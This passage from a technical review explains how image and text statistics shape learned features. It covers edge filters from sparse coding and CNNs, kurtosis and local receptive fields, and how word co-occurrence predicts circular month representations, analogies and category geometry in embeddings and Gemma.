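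Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between seeds, since many different tilings can cover the same curve. The type of SAE also affects where the boundaries between latents fall. For the days of the week, an SAE with TopK separated the latents' regions by angle, while one with the ordinary penalty separated them along straight lines.

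## Changing the images: which statistics produce edge filters

Sparse dictionaries for photographs consist mostly of edges, and so does the first layer of many image classifiers. Researchers have investigated which regularities in the photographs produce these edges by training the same algorithms on images whose statistics they control.

### Images built from known ingredients

Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on three sets of artificial images. In the first set, every pixel had an independent random value, usually close to zero and occasionally large. In the second, each image was a sum of many gratings (striped waves that cover the whole image), most of them very faint. The third set used Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out with distance from their center and are a standard mathematical model of an edge filter.

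The algorithm started from random atoms each time and recovered the patterns used to make the images, whether single pixels, gratings or Gabor functions. This happened with every penalty tested. An algorithm biased toward small patterns would have cut the gratings into pieces, and one biased toward stripes would not have recovered single pixels. The edges that the original algorithm finds in photographs therefore aren't built into the method.

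Independent pixels of equal variance have no pairwise correlations, and neither do pixels in images built from a complete set of independent, equally strong gratings. PCA therefore cannot tell the two datasets apart, but sparse coding produces completely different dictionaries for them. The Gabor functions provide a different test because they overlap, so no set of perpendicular directions could match them.

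Each of these images was a sum of independent, sparse elements, as the algorithm assumes. The tests show that the algorithm finds such elements when they exist, but they don't show that photographs are made of them.

Scrambling the phases of photographs destroys their edges but leaves their principal components unchanged, so those components do not depend on edges. Olshausen and Field reported this control only for PCA. Phase-randomized images are nearly Gaussian, so after whitening, sparse coding should not favor one dictionary over another. Testing this prediction requires training on the altered images.

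### Edge filters in trained classifiers

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet to classify photographs from ImageNet. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and many of them became oriented edge detectors, although the training objective had no term to make activations sparse.

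Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, compared AlexNet's filters with the independent and principal components of 100,000 ImageNet patches. Only the independent components looked similar to the filters. They then tracked the kurtosis of each first-layer filter's output, before any non-linear function, in three convolutional networks during training. The kurtosis started near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and levelled off. AlexNet's edge filters formed during this rise and became sharper afterwards.

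Other evidence suggests that classifiers pick up higher-order statistics relatively late. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one copy of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another on a Gaussian surrogate that matched the mean and covariance of each class. They tested both on real photographs. The two were equally accurate for about the first 50 steps, then the one trained on the surrogate fell behind. Networks trained on more realistic artificial images kept up for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, depending on how realistic the images were. The experiment measured accuracy, not filters, but the result is consistent with edge filters appearing late in training.

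One reason for the delay may be that higher-order structure takes more data to detect. Ricci and colleagues studied artificial $d$-dimensional data that are Gaussian in every direction except one, and whitened them so that pairwise correlations don't reveal that direction. FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs roughly $d^4$ samples to find it. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, needs about $d^3$. On ImageNet patches, FastICA made no progress with $2d$ samples but succeeded with $2d^2$. For a patch of 64 pixels, $2d^2$ is about 8,000 samples, whereas $d^4$ is almost 17 million. They attribute the difference to the strongly non-Gaussian structure of photographs.

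Training on photographs doesn't always produce edge filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared four learning rules for training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All four produced first-layer filters that looked like patches of opposing colors instead of oriented edges. A score for how strongly a filter favors one spatial frequency averaged 1.99 after standard training and 1.73 for untrained filters, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in both cases.

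An 11-by-11 filter covers only a small part of the image, so AlexNet can't show whether training would make a filter local if it could cover the whole image. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives every pixel. These networks usually don't develop local filters when they learn to classify photographs, so researchers designed a simpler task to find out what would make local filters develop.

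### One task, with and without sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, generated images of 28 by 28 pixels whose sharpness they could adjust. They started with smooth Gaussian noise $z$, in which nearby pixels have similar values and the correlations are the same everywhere in the image. They then passed each pixel through an S-shaped function:

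$$x_i = \frac{1}{Z(g)}\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{g z_i}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1 and the gain $g$ sets the sharpness. With $g = 0.1$, values of 1 and 2 become 0.080 and 0.159 before scaling, so the function hardly distorts the noise and the image stays blurry. With $g = 3$, they become 0.997 and 1.000. Nearly all the pixels are then close to one of two extremes, and the image breaks up into light and dark regions with sharp borders.

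The images belonged to two classes that differed only in the correlation length between pixels, which was 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other. A network with 100 hidden units was trained to tell the classes apart, with new images at every step so that it couldn't memorize them.

The network was more than 98% accurate. About half of its hidden units learned local filters, with large weights in one small region and near-zero weights elsewhere. These units detected the class with longer correlations. The others detected the class with shorter correlations, and their weights formed rapidly oscillating waves across the whole image.

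To measure how local a filter is, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 for a filter with all its weight on one pixel and 1/784 for a filter with equal weights on all 784 pixels. A wave across the image has a ratio only slightly higher than 1/784.

They then replaced each class with a Gaussian surrogate that had the same covariance as the sharpened images, not the original noise, so both datasets contained any change the S-shaped function made to the pairwise correlations. The same network was only slightly less accurate on the surrogates, and its units again split into two groups, but both groups learned waves and the inverse participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training.

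The local filters must therefore have come from higher-order statistics. The small difference in accuracy also shows that networks with very different features can perform similarly well, so good performance is weak evidence of which features a network has learned.

Local filters also emerged with a different activation function and loss. In the main experiments, Ingrosso and Goldt fixed the output weights and trained only the hidden layer. When they trained both layers, the local filters were less stable, and some that became local early on later also acquired a wave-like component.

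### Photographs and their Gaussian surrogates

Fully connected networks trained on real photographs can develop local filters if researchers also remove most of the connections. In iterative magnitude pruning, they train a network, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values from early in training, and train again. In 2022, Franco Pellegrini and Giulio Biroli found that the surviving connections tend to link each hidden unit to a small region of the image.

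Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, repeated the procedure on ImageNet32, which is ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and on a Gaussian surrogate of it. Each round removed 30% of the remaining weights, leaving about 2.8% after ten rounds. The surviving connections formed local clusters when the networks were trained on the photographs, but were scattered across the image with no obvious structure when they were trained on the surrogates. Each result held across three separately trained networks.

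A network may also learn less from surrogates of photographs, because they lack much of the information that distinguishes one kind of object from another. Poor learning could itself leave the connections scattered. This objection applies less to Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, because their network did almost as well on the surrogates.

To find out why pruning has this effect, Redman and colleagues calculated how removing each weight would change the kurtosis of its unit's weighted sum of the pixels. On average, pruning removed weights at the point when their removal would make this sum less Gaussian. For example, until the seventh round, removing the weights that would be pruned in the eighth would have made the sums more Gaussian. After the seventh round, removing them would make the sums less Gaussian. Deleting weights at random did not produce a comparable increase in kurtosis, so fewer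 connections alone do not explain the increase. The surviving connections were local, like independent components, but their exact patterns differed.

### How a filter becomes local

To understand the mechanism, Ingrosso and Goldt studied a single hidden unit with weights $w$. They approximated its activation function by a cubic and averaged the training updates over the data. Leaving out the separate contributions of the two classes, the weights change according to

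$$\dot w = \alpha\, C w + \beta\, \Delta T(w,w,w).$$

$C$ is the covariance matrix, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task and the current state of the unit. $\Delta T$ is the fourth-order cumulant, which measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply:

$$\Delta T_{ijkl} = \langle x_i x_j x_k x_l\rangle - C_{ij}C_{kl} - C_{ik}C_{jl} - C_{il}C_{jk}.$$

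It is zero for Gaussian data. If all four indices refer to the same pixel and that pixel is always 1 or −1, it equals $1 - 3 = -2$.

For Gaussian data, only the first term remains, and the weights settle into a few waves for the same reason that principal components do. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second term for sharp images, the filter did not become local at any sharpness. With the term included, the filter became more local as the gain increased. They then broke down the cumulant into simple patterns, much as PCA breaks down a covariance matrix. The leading patterns were local bumps, and their width changed with the correlation length in the same way as the learned filters' width.

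Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived a more specific condition for the same kind of task. They assumed that distant pixels are nearly independent, that the statistics are the same at every position, and that reversing light and dark makes no difference. For pixels of variance 1, early training then approximately follows

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\,\dot w = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\,w,$$

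where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the classes with shorter and longer correlations, and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The expression in brackets gives, for each pixel, its correlation with the unit's weighted sum in the class with longer correlations. The function $\varphi$ turns that correlation into growth of the pixel's weight, and the last term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

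The shape of $\varphi$ depends only on the distribution of a single pixel's values. For Gaussian pixels, it is a straight line, $\varphi(a) = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,a$. For pixels that are always 1 or −1, it curves upwards. At a correlation of 0.2, growth is almost the same in both cases, 0.160 for Gaussian pixels and 0.162 for ±1 pixels. At 0.8, it is 0.64 and 0.82. When $\varphi$ curves upwards, a region that starts with slightly larger weights, and so correlates more strongly with the unit's sum, grows disproportionately fast and comes to dominate the filter.

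The curve bends upwards when the pixel values have negative excess kurtosis, meaning shorter tails than a Gaussian. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that sufficiently negative kurtosis would make the filter local and sufficiently positive kurtosis would prevent it. Simulations with two families of artificial data confirmed this, with very similar results across 30 random starts. For two-valued pixels, they also used the equation to predict where the filter would form, and its peak was exactly where predicted in 26 of 28 runs. A network with ten hidden units also learned local filters when the pixels' excess kurtosis was −0.93 and slow waves when it was 3.28.

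### Non-Gaussian images that still give waves

The condition on kurtosis means that images can be far from Gaussian without producing local filters. Lufkin and colleagues also proved this for elliptical distributions, a large class of data with the same oval contours as a Gaussian but with any variation in the overall strength of the patterns. They showed that, under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices, training a single unit on such data can only end with a wave-shaped filter. In one test, the unit's weighted sum had infinite kurtosis, and its filter still became a wave across all 40 inputs.

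Photographs that differ only in contrast have this kind of structure, and Eichhorn and colleagues found that a similar model describes natural image patches better than ICA does. If the theory applies to photographs, much of their higher-order structure does not help make filters local, and locality depends on more specific properties, such as pixels changing together at a border.

It is less clear how well the theory applies to networks trained on photographs. In Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial images, the kurtosis of the units' weighted sums fell as their filters became local. In networks trained on photographs, it rose, both in AlexNet and during pruning. Redman and colleagues point out that their results seem to conflict with Lufkin and colleagues' condition, although the condition concerns the values of individual pixels, whereas the pruning study measured weighted sums of many pixels.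 Even so, local filters may form through a different process in networks trained on the artificial images than in those trained on photographs.

The learning algorithm also matters. Lufkin and colleagues ran ICA on artificial data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66. Their theory predicts that a network would learn waves from such data, but ICA found local filters. ICA searches for any departure from a Gaussian, whereas the network's training rule amplifies local differences only when the pixels have short tails.

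The theory also explains only part of what makes an edge filter, because the filters it describes are local but have no preferred orientation. Olshausen and Field's Gabor images produce oriented filters, but only because the researchers put oriented elements into them. Ricci and colleagues call it an open challenge to find a model of artificial images that produces filters that are both local and oriented.

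### Deeper layers

Most of these experiments examine filters that act directly on pixels. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) tested how much each layer of AlexNet needs from its training images. They trained the network on more than a million variants of a single photograph, made by cropping, rotating, rescaling and recoloring it. One of their training methods, DeepCluster, uses no labels. It repeatedly groups images by the network's activations and trains the network to predict the groups. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to recognize ImageNet categories. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

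| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million images with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| 1.28 million images, DeepCluster | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| One photograph, DeepCluster | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

A single photograph was enough to train the first layer, whose filters included edges and color blobs. The second layer nearly matched that of DeepCluster trained on the full collection. The gap widened in deeper layers, where labels also made a much bigger difference. One large photograph contains edges at many angles, and rescaling it provides them at many sizes. In a smaller experiment with a single drawing, rescaling raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points at every layer, more than any other alteration. Asano and colleagues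 conclude that the early layers contain only limited information about the statistics of natural images.

In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) changed the image statistics and tested the output of a much deeper network, ResNet-50. They trained it without labels on artificial images, then fitted a linear classifier to recognize 100 ImageNet categories from its final activations.

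| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11% |
| Random overlapping shapes | 38% |
| Noise with realistic frequencies, colors and sparse responses to local filters | 56% |
| Mixture of four kinds of artificial image | 61% |
| Photographs of places | 76% |
| ImageNet photographs | 86% |

Simple statistics therefore account for a good deal of the final layer's usefulness, but photographs add much more. The overlapping shapes are full of sharp edges yet scored well below the noise, so sharp edges alone are not the main factor at this depth. Baradad and colleagues found that the variety of the images matters as well as their resemblance to photographs.

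A linear classifier's accuracy can't show whether the deeper features learned from noise are the same as those learned from photographs. Redman and colleagues found a more direct clue in the second layer of their pruned network, where the kurtosis of the weighted sums increased with each round of pruning, as it had in the first layer. They measured this only in a shallow, fully connected network, where a local pattern of connections in the second layer is harder to interpret because its inputs are hidden units instead of pixels.

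## Predicting language-model geometry from word co-occurrence

In the experiments with altered images, researchers remove a regularity from the data and train again. With text, they can sometimes calculate the result without training a model. They use a table of how often words occur together to predict where a model should place the months of the year, or "queen" relative to "king", and compare the predictions with real models.

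### The normalized co-occurrence matrix

Levy and Goldberg identified the table that word2vec would reproduce if its vectors had enough dimensions. Real embeddings have only a few hundred dimensions, so they can only approximate the table, and many approximations are possible. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows which approximation a slightly simplified word2vec learns.

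Let $x$ be the dot product of the vectors for words $i$ and $j$. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding the two words together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. Leaving out some weights, the pair contributes

$$P_{ij}\log(1+e^{-x}) + P_iP_j\log(1+e^{x})$$

to word2vec's loss. For small $x$, $\log(1+e^{\pm x})$ is approximately $\log 2 \pm x/2 + x^2/8$, so the loss is approximately a constant plus

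$$-\tfrac12(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)\,x + \tfrac18(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)\,x^2 .$$

This is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

The table of these values is the normalized co-occurrence matrix. A score of 0 means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts. If they occur together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, the score is 0.40 and the PMI is 0.41. At 20 times as often, as in the example of "Canada" and "snow", the score is 1.81 and the PMI is 3.00. The two measures differ most for pairs that never occur together, where PMI is minus infinity but the score is only −2.

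Karkada and colleagues also weighted the pairs so that errors on all of them count equally, which roughly imitates word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words. Training then amounts to finding the vectors whose dot products best match $M^\star$ in the least-squares sense. The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix gives the same vector times a number, its eigenvalue. If $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors, each of length 1 and in order from the largest eigenvalue down, the best $d$-dimensional vector for word $i$ is

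$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\big),$$

apart from a rotation of the whole embedding. Training from small random vectors learns these components one at a time. A component with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long, so stopping early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

To check the simplifications, the researchers built 200-dimensional embeddings for 10,000 words from 2 billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec scored 68.0% on a standard set of analogy questions, and embeddings calculated directly from $M^\star$ scored 66.3%. A least-squares fit to PMI scored 8.4% because it uses most of its capacity to fit the huge negative values of rare pairs. Setting those values to zero raised the score to only 50.6%.

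The first few components correspond to broad topics on Wikipedia. The words closest to the first are personal names, those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third concern geography. Later components are harder to interpret. For example, the words closest to word2vec's hundredth component include "il", "northern", "worker" and "laid".

### Why the months form a circle

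Joshua Engels and colleagues found that large language models represent the months of the year as a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced this to a regularity in text that they call translation symmetry, which means that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and March are two months apart, as are June and August, so both pairs occur together about equally often relative to chance.

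Four seasons are enough to show how this leads to a circle. Suppose each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.2 with the seasons next to it and −0.4 with the opposite one. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1 & 0.2 & -0.4\\ -0.4 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always waves around the cycle:

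| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |

The first pattern is the same for every season, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average, leaving the two patterns with eigenvalue 1.4 as the leading components. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by $\sqrt{1.4}$ puts the seasons at the corners of a square, with winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). The last pattern adds a small third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the square into a shallow saddle. With twelve months instead of four seasons, the square becomes a circle, which has the same saddle shape in three dimensions.

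Translation symmetry guarantees that the components are waves, but not that the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. If neighboring seasons scored −0.4 and opposite ones 0.2, the alternating pattern would have the largest eigenvalue, 2.0, and the leading component would put winter and summer at the same point. The circle therefore also depends on scores falling as the interval grows. On Wikipedia they fall roughly exponentially. The months' scores with themselves don't fit this curve, but this doesn't disrupt the circle. In the seasons example, raising every season's score with itself from 1 to 2 adds 1 to each eigenvalue and leaves the patterns and their order unchanged.

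The principal components of image patches are waves for the same reason.

The calculation also covers sequences that don't wrap around, such as years. The leading components are again slow waves, but the two ends don't meet, so the years lie along an open curve. This helps explain why a linear formula can recover the year from a model's activations. A weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. For places on a map, the waves run in two directions, and the same accuracy requires more of them.

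### Comparing the prediction with models

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. They also recorded the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both cases, the months formed a circle in the right order and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. They had fitted the theory's few free parameters to the co-occurrence counts, not to the embeddings or activations. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry. Such kinks are expected if the counts determine the shape.

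For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that how often two states co-occur depends only on the distance between them on the map. The predicted components, which vary slowly across the country, resembled those of the Wikipedia embeddings, Gemma and a separate text embedding model. This test is looser because they chose the parameters by eye.

The theory predicts shapes better than sizes. It gets the relative sizes of the waves about right but usually not their absolute scale, partly because the simplest version assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, whereas about half are negative on Wikipedia. Each comparison also uses PCA on the vectors of a single group of words. The comparison for months, for example, shows how the months differ from each other, but not how prominent their circle is in the whole model. Some of Gemma's geometry is unrelated to meaning. The model processes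 years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the states, the researchers left out Gemma's first principal component because it mainly separated one-token names from two-token names.

The theory derives the geometry of word embeddings from how they are trained, but for Gemma the only evidence is that the theory's predictions match the model's activations. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) comes closer to explaining language models. It uses a simplified model of next-word prediction in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

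### Erasing the pairs of months

The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues set all the scores among the twelve months to 0 in the co-occurrence table, so it does not come only from pairs of months. Their abstract describes this change as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but that would be a different test. Deleting those sentences would also remove the other words in them, and it would push the months' scores towards −2, as if writers avoided mentioning two months together.

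The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings built from the edited table. The dot products of the months' vectors closely matched the original scores, even though those scores were no longer in the table.

The circle remains because many other words also vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often with "August". Suppose each of the four seasons in the example has nine such words with the same scores as the season's name. The table then has 40 words, and the eigenvalue of the leading pair rises from 1.4 to 14. Setting the 16 scores among the season names to 0 would leave only zeros in the original four-word table, but it changes each eigenvalue of the larger table by at most 1.4. In the two leading components, the names move inward from 0.84 to 0.76 but remain at the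 corners of a square.

More generally, Karkada and colleagues gave each word $i$ a time of year $t_i$ when it is most common, and assumed that its probability at time $t$ is $P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)]$, where $g$ is highest at 0. Averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big],$$

where $K$ depends only on the shape of $g$. Translation symmetry therefore follows from the shared influence of the season. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of erased scores stays the same. Compression matters too. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the edited table exactly would reproduce its zeros, and the circle would disappear.

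In a smaller test, the researchers used a table of just the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again without the scores among the months. The circle reappeared, but when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. They had ranked words as seasonal by how closely their vectors followed the months' annual cycle, so it isn't surprising that such words can restore the circle, but the test does show that ten are enough.

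### Analogies and categories

Word embeddings can complete analogies by arithmetic. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Earlier work connected this to word counts. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions on co-occurrence for the arithmetic to work, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves, with explicit error terms, that it follows from pointwise mutual information (PMI) when the words in an analogy are related by similar paraphrases. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a model in which each word is a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not and male or female.

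Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, an attribute of strength $s$ multiplies the chance rate by $1+s$ if two words share it and by $1-s$ if they differ. Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.2. "King" and "queen" then occur together $1.6 \times 0.8 = 1.28$ times as often as chance predicts. PMI is the logarithm of this number, so the product becomes a sum with one term per attribute. If $a$ and $b$ are the values of an attribute in the two words, each 1 or −1, then

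$$\log(1+s\,ab) = \text{constant} + \beta\,ab, \qquad \beta = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}.$$

The constant is the same for every pair of words and doesn't affect analogies. What remains is the dot product of vectors that have one coordinate, $\sqrt{\beta}\,a$, for each attribute. For royalty $\sqrt\beta$ is 0.83, and for gender it is 0.45:

| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.83 | 0.45 |
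| queen | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| man | −0.83 | 0.45 |
| woman | −0.83 | −0.45 |

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" is (0.83, −0.45), which is exactly "queen". Without the logarithm, the vectors would have a third coordinate proportional to the product of the two attributes. That product is 1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "man" and "queen", so the arithmetic would give 3, while the value for "queen" is −1. This explains why embeddings of raw co-occurrence ratios complete analogies well with few dimensions but get worse when added dimensions include the weaker product terms. On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues found that taking the logarithm improved accuracy on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, and that accuracy levelled off instead of falling as they added dimensions.

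As with the months, removing the scores of all pairs that exemplify a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", hardly lowered accuracy on that relation. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues had obtained a similar result in 2020 by removing sentences that contained both words of a pair from the corpus, which the months experiment did not do. Gender affects how a word co-occurs with thousands of others, so direct pairs such as "king" and "queen" are a tiny part of the evidence.

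Categories add a third kind of geometry. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words tend to occur together more often when they are closer in WordNet's tree of general and specific terms. The average co-occurrence score in their data falls with the number of steps $n$ between two words approximately as $1.967\,e^{-1.235n}$. For a seven-word tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and two examples under each, this formula gives the contrast between plants and animals an eigenvalue of about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the contrast between "bird" and "fish". Broad divisions should therefore appear in earlier components than fine ones.

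Nava and Wyart tested this prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. They used Wikipedia-style word embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. Both sets of vectors matched the predicted components much better than versions with shuffled words did.

Nava and Wyart's result also bears on a proposal by Kiho Park and colleagues about why language models represent categories as they do. If a model is to change "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal", the part of its vector specific to birds should be perpendicular to the part for animals. Park and colleagues found roughly this pattern in language models. Nava and Wyart found it too, in vectors calculated from the co-occurrence formula alone, so the pattern doesn't require a mechanism for handling categories. They also conclude that the organization "may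 be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because their calculation shows only that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern. Pressure to make useful predictions could still reinforce it in a language model.

### The circle in raw bags of words

All these calculations start from an already normalized table. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the circle in data closer to raw text. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into overlapping or neighboring stretches of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. This gave about 1.6 million training samples, each a list of 10,000 ones and zeros called a bag of words because it ignores word order and repetition.

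Before training any network or calculating any embedding, the researchers applied PCA to just the twelve columns for the months. The first two components formed a circle.

They then trained an autoencoder to compress each sample to $m$ numbers and rebuild it. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has fewer hidden dimensions than inputs, so the words must share them. With $w_i$ as the vector for word $i$ and $f_i$ equal to 1 if the word is present, the reconstruction is

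$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is interference from other words. In the usual account of superposition, this interference is noise. A network limits it by making the vectors nearly perpendicular, then removes what remains with the ReLU and a negative offset $b_i$. Prieto and colleagues point out that interference can help when words are correlated, and they call this constructive interference.

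Suppose the autoencoder has no offset or ReLU and uses only two dimensions for the months, placing them evenly around a circle. The best such arrangement has $w_i \cdot w_j = \tfrac16\cos\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between months $i$ and $j$. If only January is present, its reconstruction is 0.17 instead of the correct value of 1. If December and February are also present, each adds 0.14, raising the reconstruction to 0.46. Neighboring months often appear together, so the overlap between their vectors is usually useful.

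In the trained autoencoder, "December" similarly contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel. In an extreme case, the autoencoder barely reconstructs "Beatles" when it is the only word present, but other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When names connected with the Beatles appear without "Beatles" itself, the ReLU and the offset suppress the false signal, so the two ways of dealing with interference work together.

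With $m = 1{,}000$, the months' vectors in the trained autoencoder formed the same circle as the raw columns. Such structure depends on how tightly the network has to compress. At $m = 200$, words formed clear clusters by subject. The clusters weakened at $m = 800$ but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This penalty favors projecting onto the $m$ leading components, which requires a total squared weight of only $m$, whereas giving each of the 10,000 words its own nearly perpendicular direction requires close to 10,000. As the autoencoder grew, the months became perpendicular and lost their circle before the Roman numerals lost their order, probably because months are more common and get their own dimensions sooner.

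The autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, but a circle of months and similar clusters also appeared in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. Remembering which words occur together helps with that task, so the task is closer to the autoencoder's than to ordinary next-word prediction.

### Circles that come from the task

Circles can form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add pairs of whole numbers modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. Each pair appeared only once, so no numbers occurred together more often than others. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because sines and cosines are useful for this kind of addition. A second network learned to predict the direction from one US city to another, and its city vectors contained a map of the cities.

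In both cases, the network relied on the structure. Keeping only the directions that encoded sines and cosines left the addition network 94% accurate, while removing them left it 3% accurate. For the cities, the figures were 93% and 22%.

A circle alone therefore isn't enough to determine its origin. For the months, the co-occurrence counts predict the shape and many of its details, so the data are the simplest explanation. A language model could still use the circle to work out which month comes five months after November, and training on such questions could sharpen the circle.

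### What a table of word pairs leaves out

The table has a single row for "May", which is both a month and a common verb. Its word embedding therefore lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when calculating most of their components. Gemma shows the same distortion when the prompt is just the name of a month, but with the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades over successive layers. The pairwise theory predicts the circle but not how the model moves "May" onto it.

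The same limit applies to many features that interest interpretability researchers, such as the atom Yun and colleagues found for "left" as a verb. These features may depend on word order or on three or more words at once, which a table of word pairs doesn't record, so we can infer little about them from its success with months and states.

The theory also predicts principal components, which differ from the atoms of a sparse dictionary. In the four-season example, the two leading components have the same eigenvalue, so any two perpendicular axes in their plane are equally valid as principal components. A sparse code might instead have one atom for each season. Sparse autoencoders divide curves among many latents, in ways that vary between runs.

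For static word embeddings, the co-occurrence counts determine the atoms indirectly. One can calculate the vectors from $M^\star$ and then run sparse coding on them, as Arora and colleagues did with similar embeddings, but none of these theories gives a formula for the resulting atoms. Even this indirect method is unavailable for a language model's activations, which change with every sentence.

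## Dictionaries from networks with random weights

No formula predicts which atoms a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will find in a language model's activations, but researchers can measure how much the atoms depend on training by fitting the same kind of SAE to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any interpretable atom in it must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE.

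### Why sparse structure survives a random layer

Suppose that every data point has a sparse description $x = Az$, and that a layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ of random weights. Then

$$Wx = W(Az) = (WA)\,z .$$

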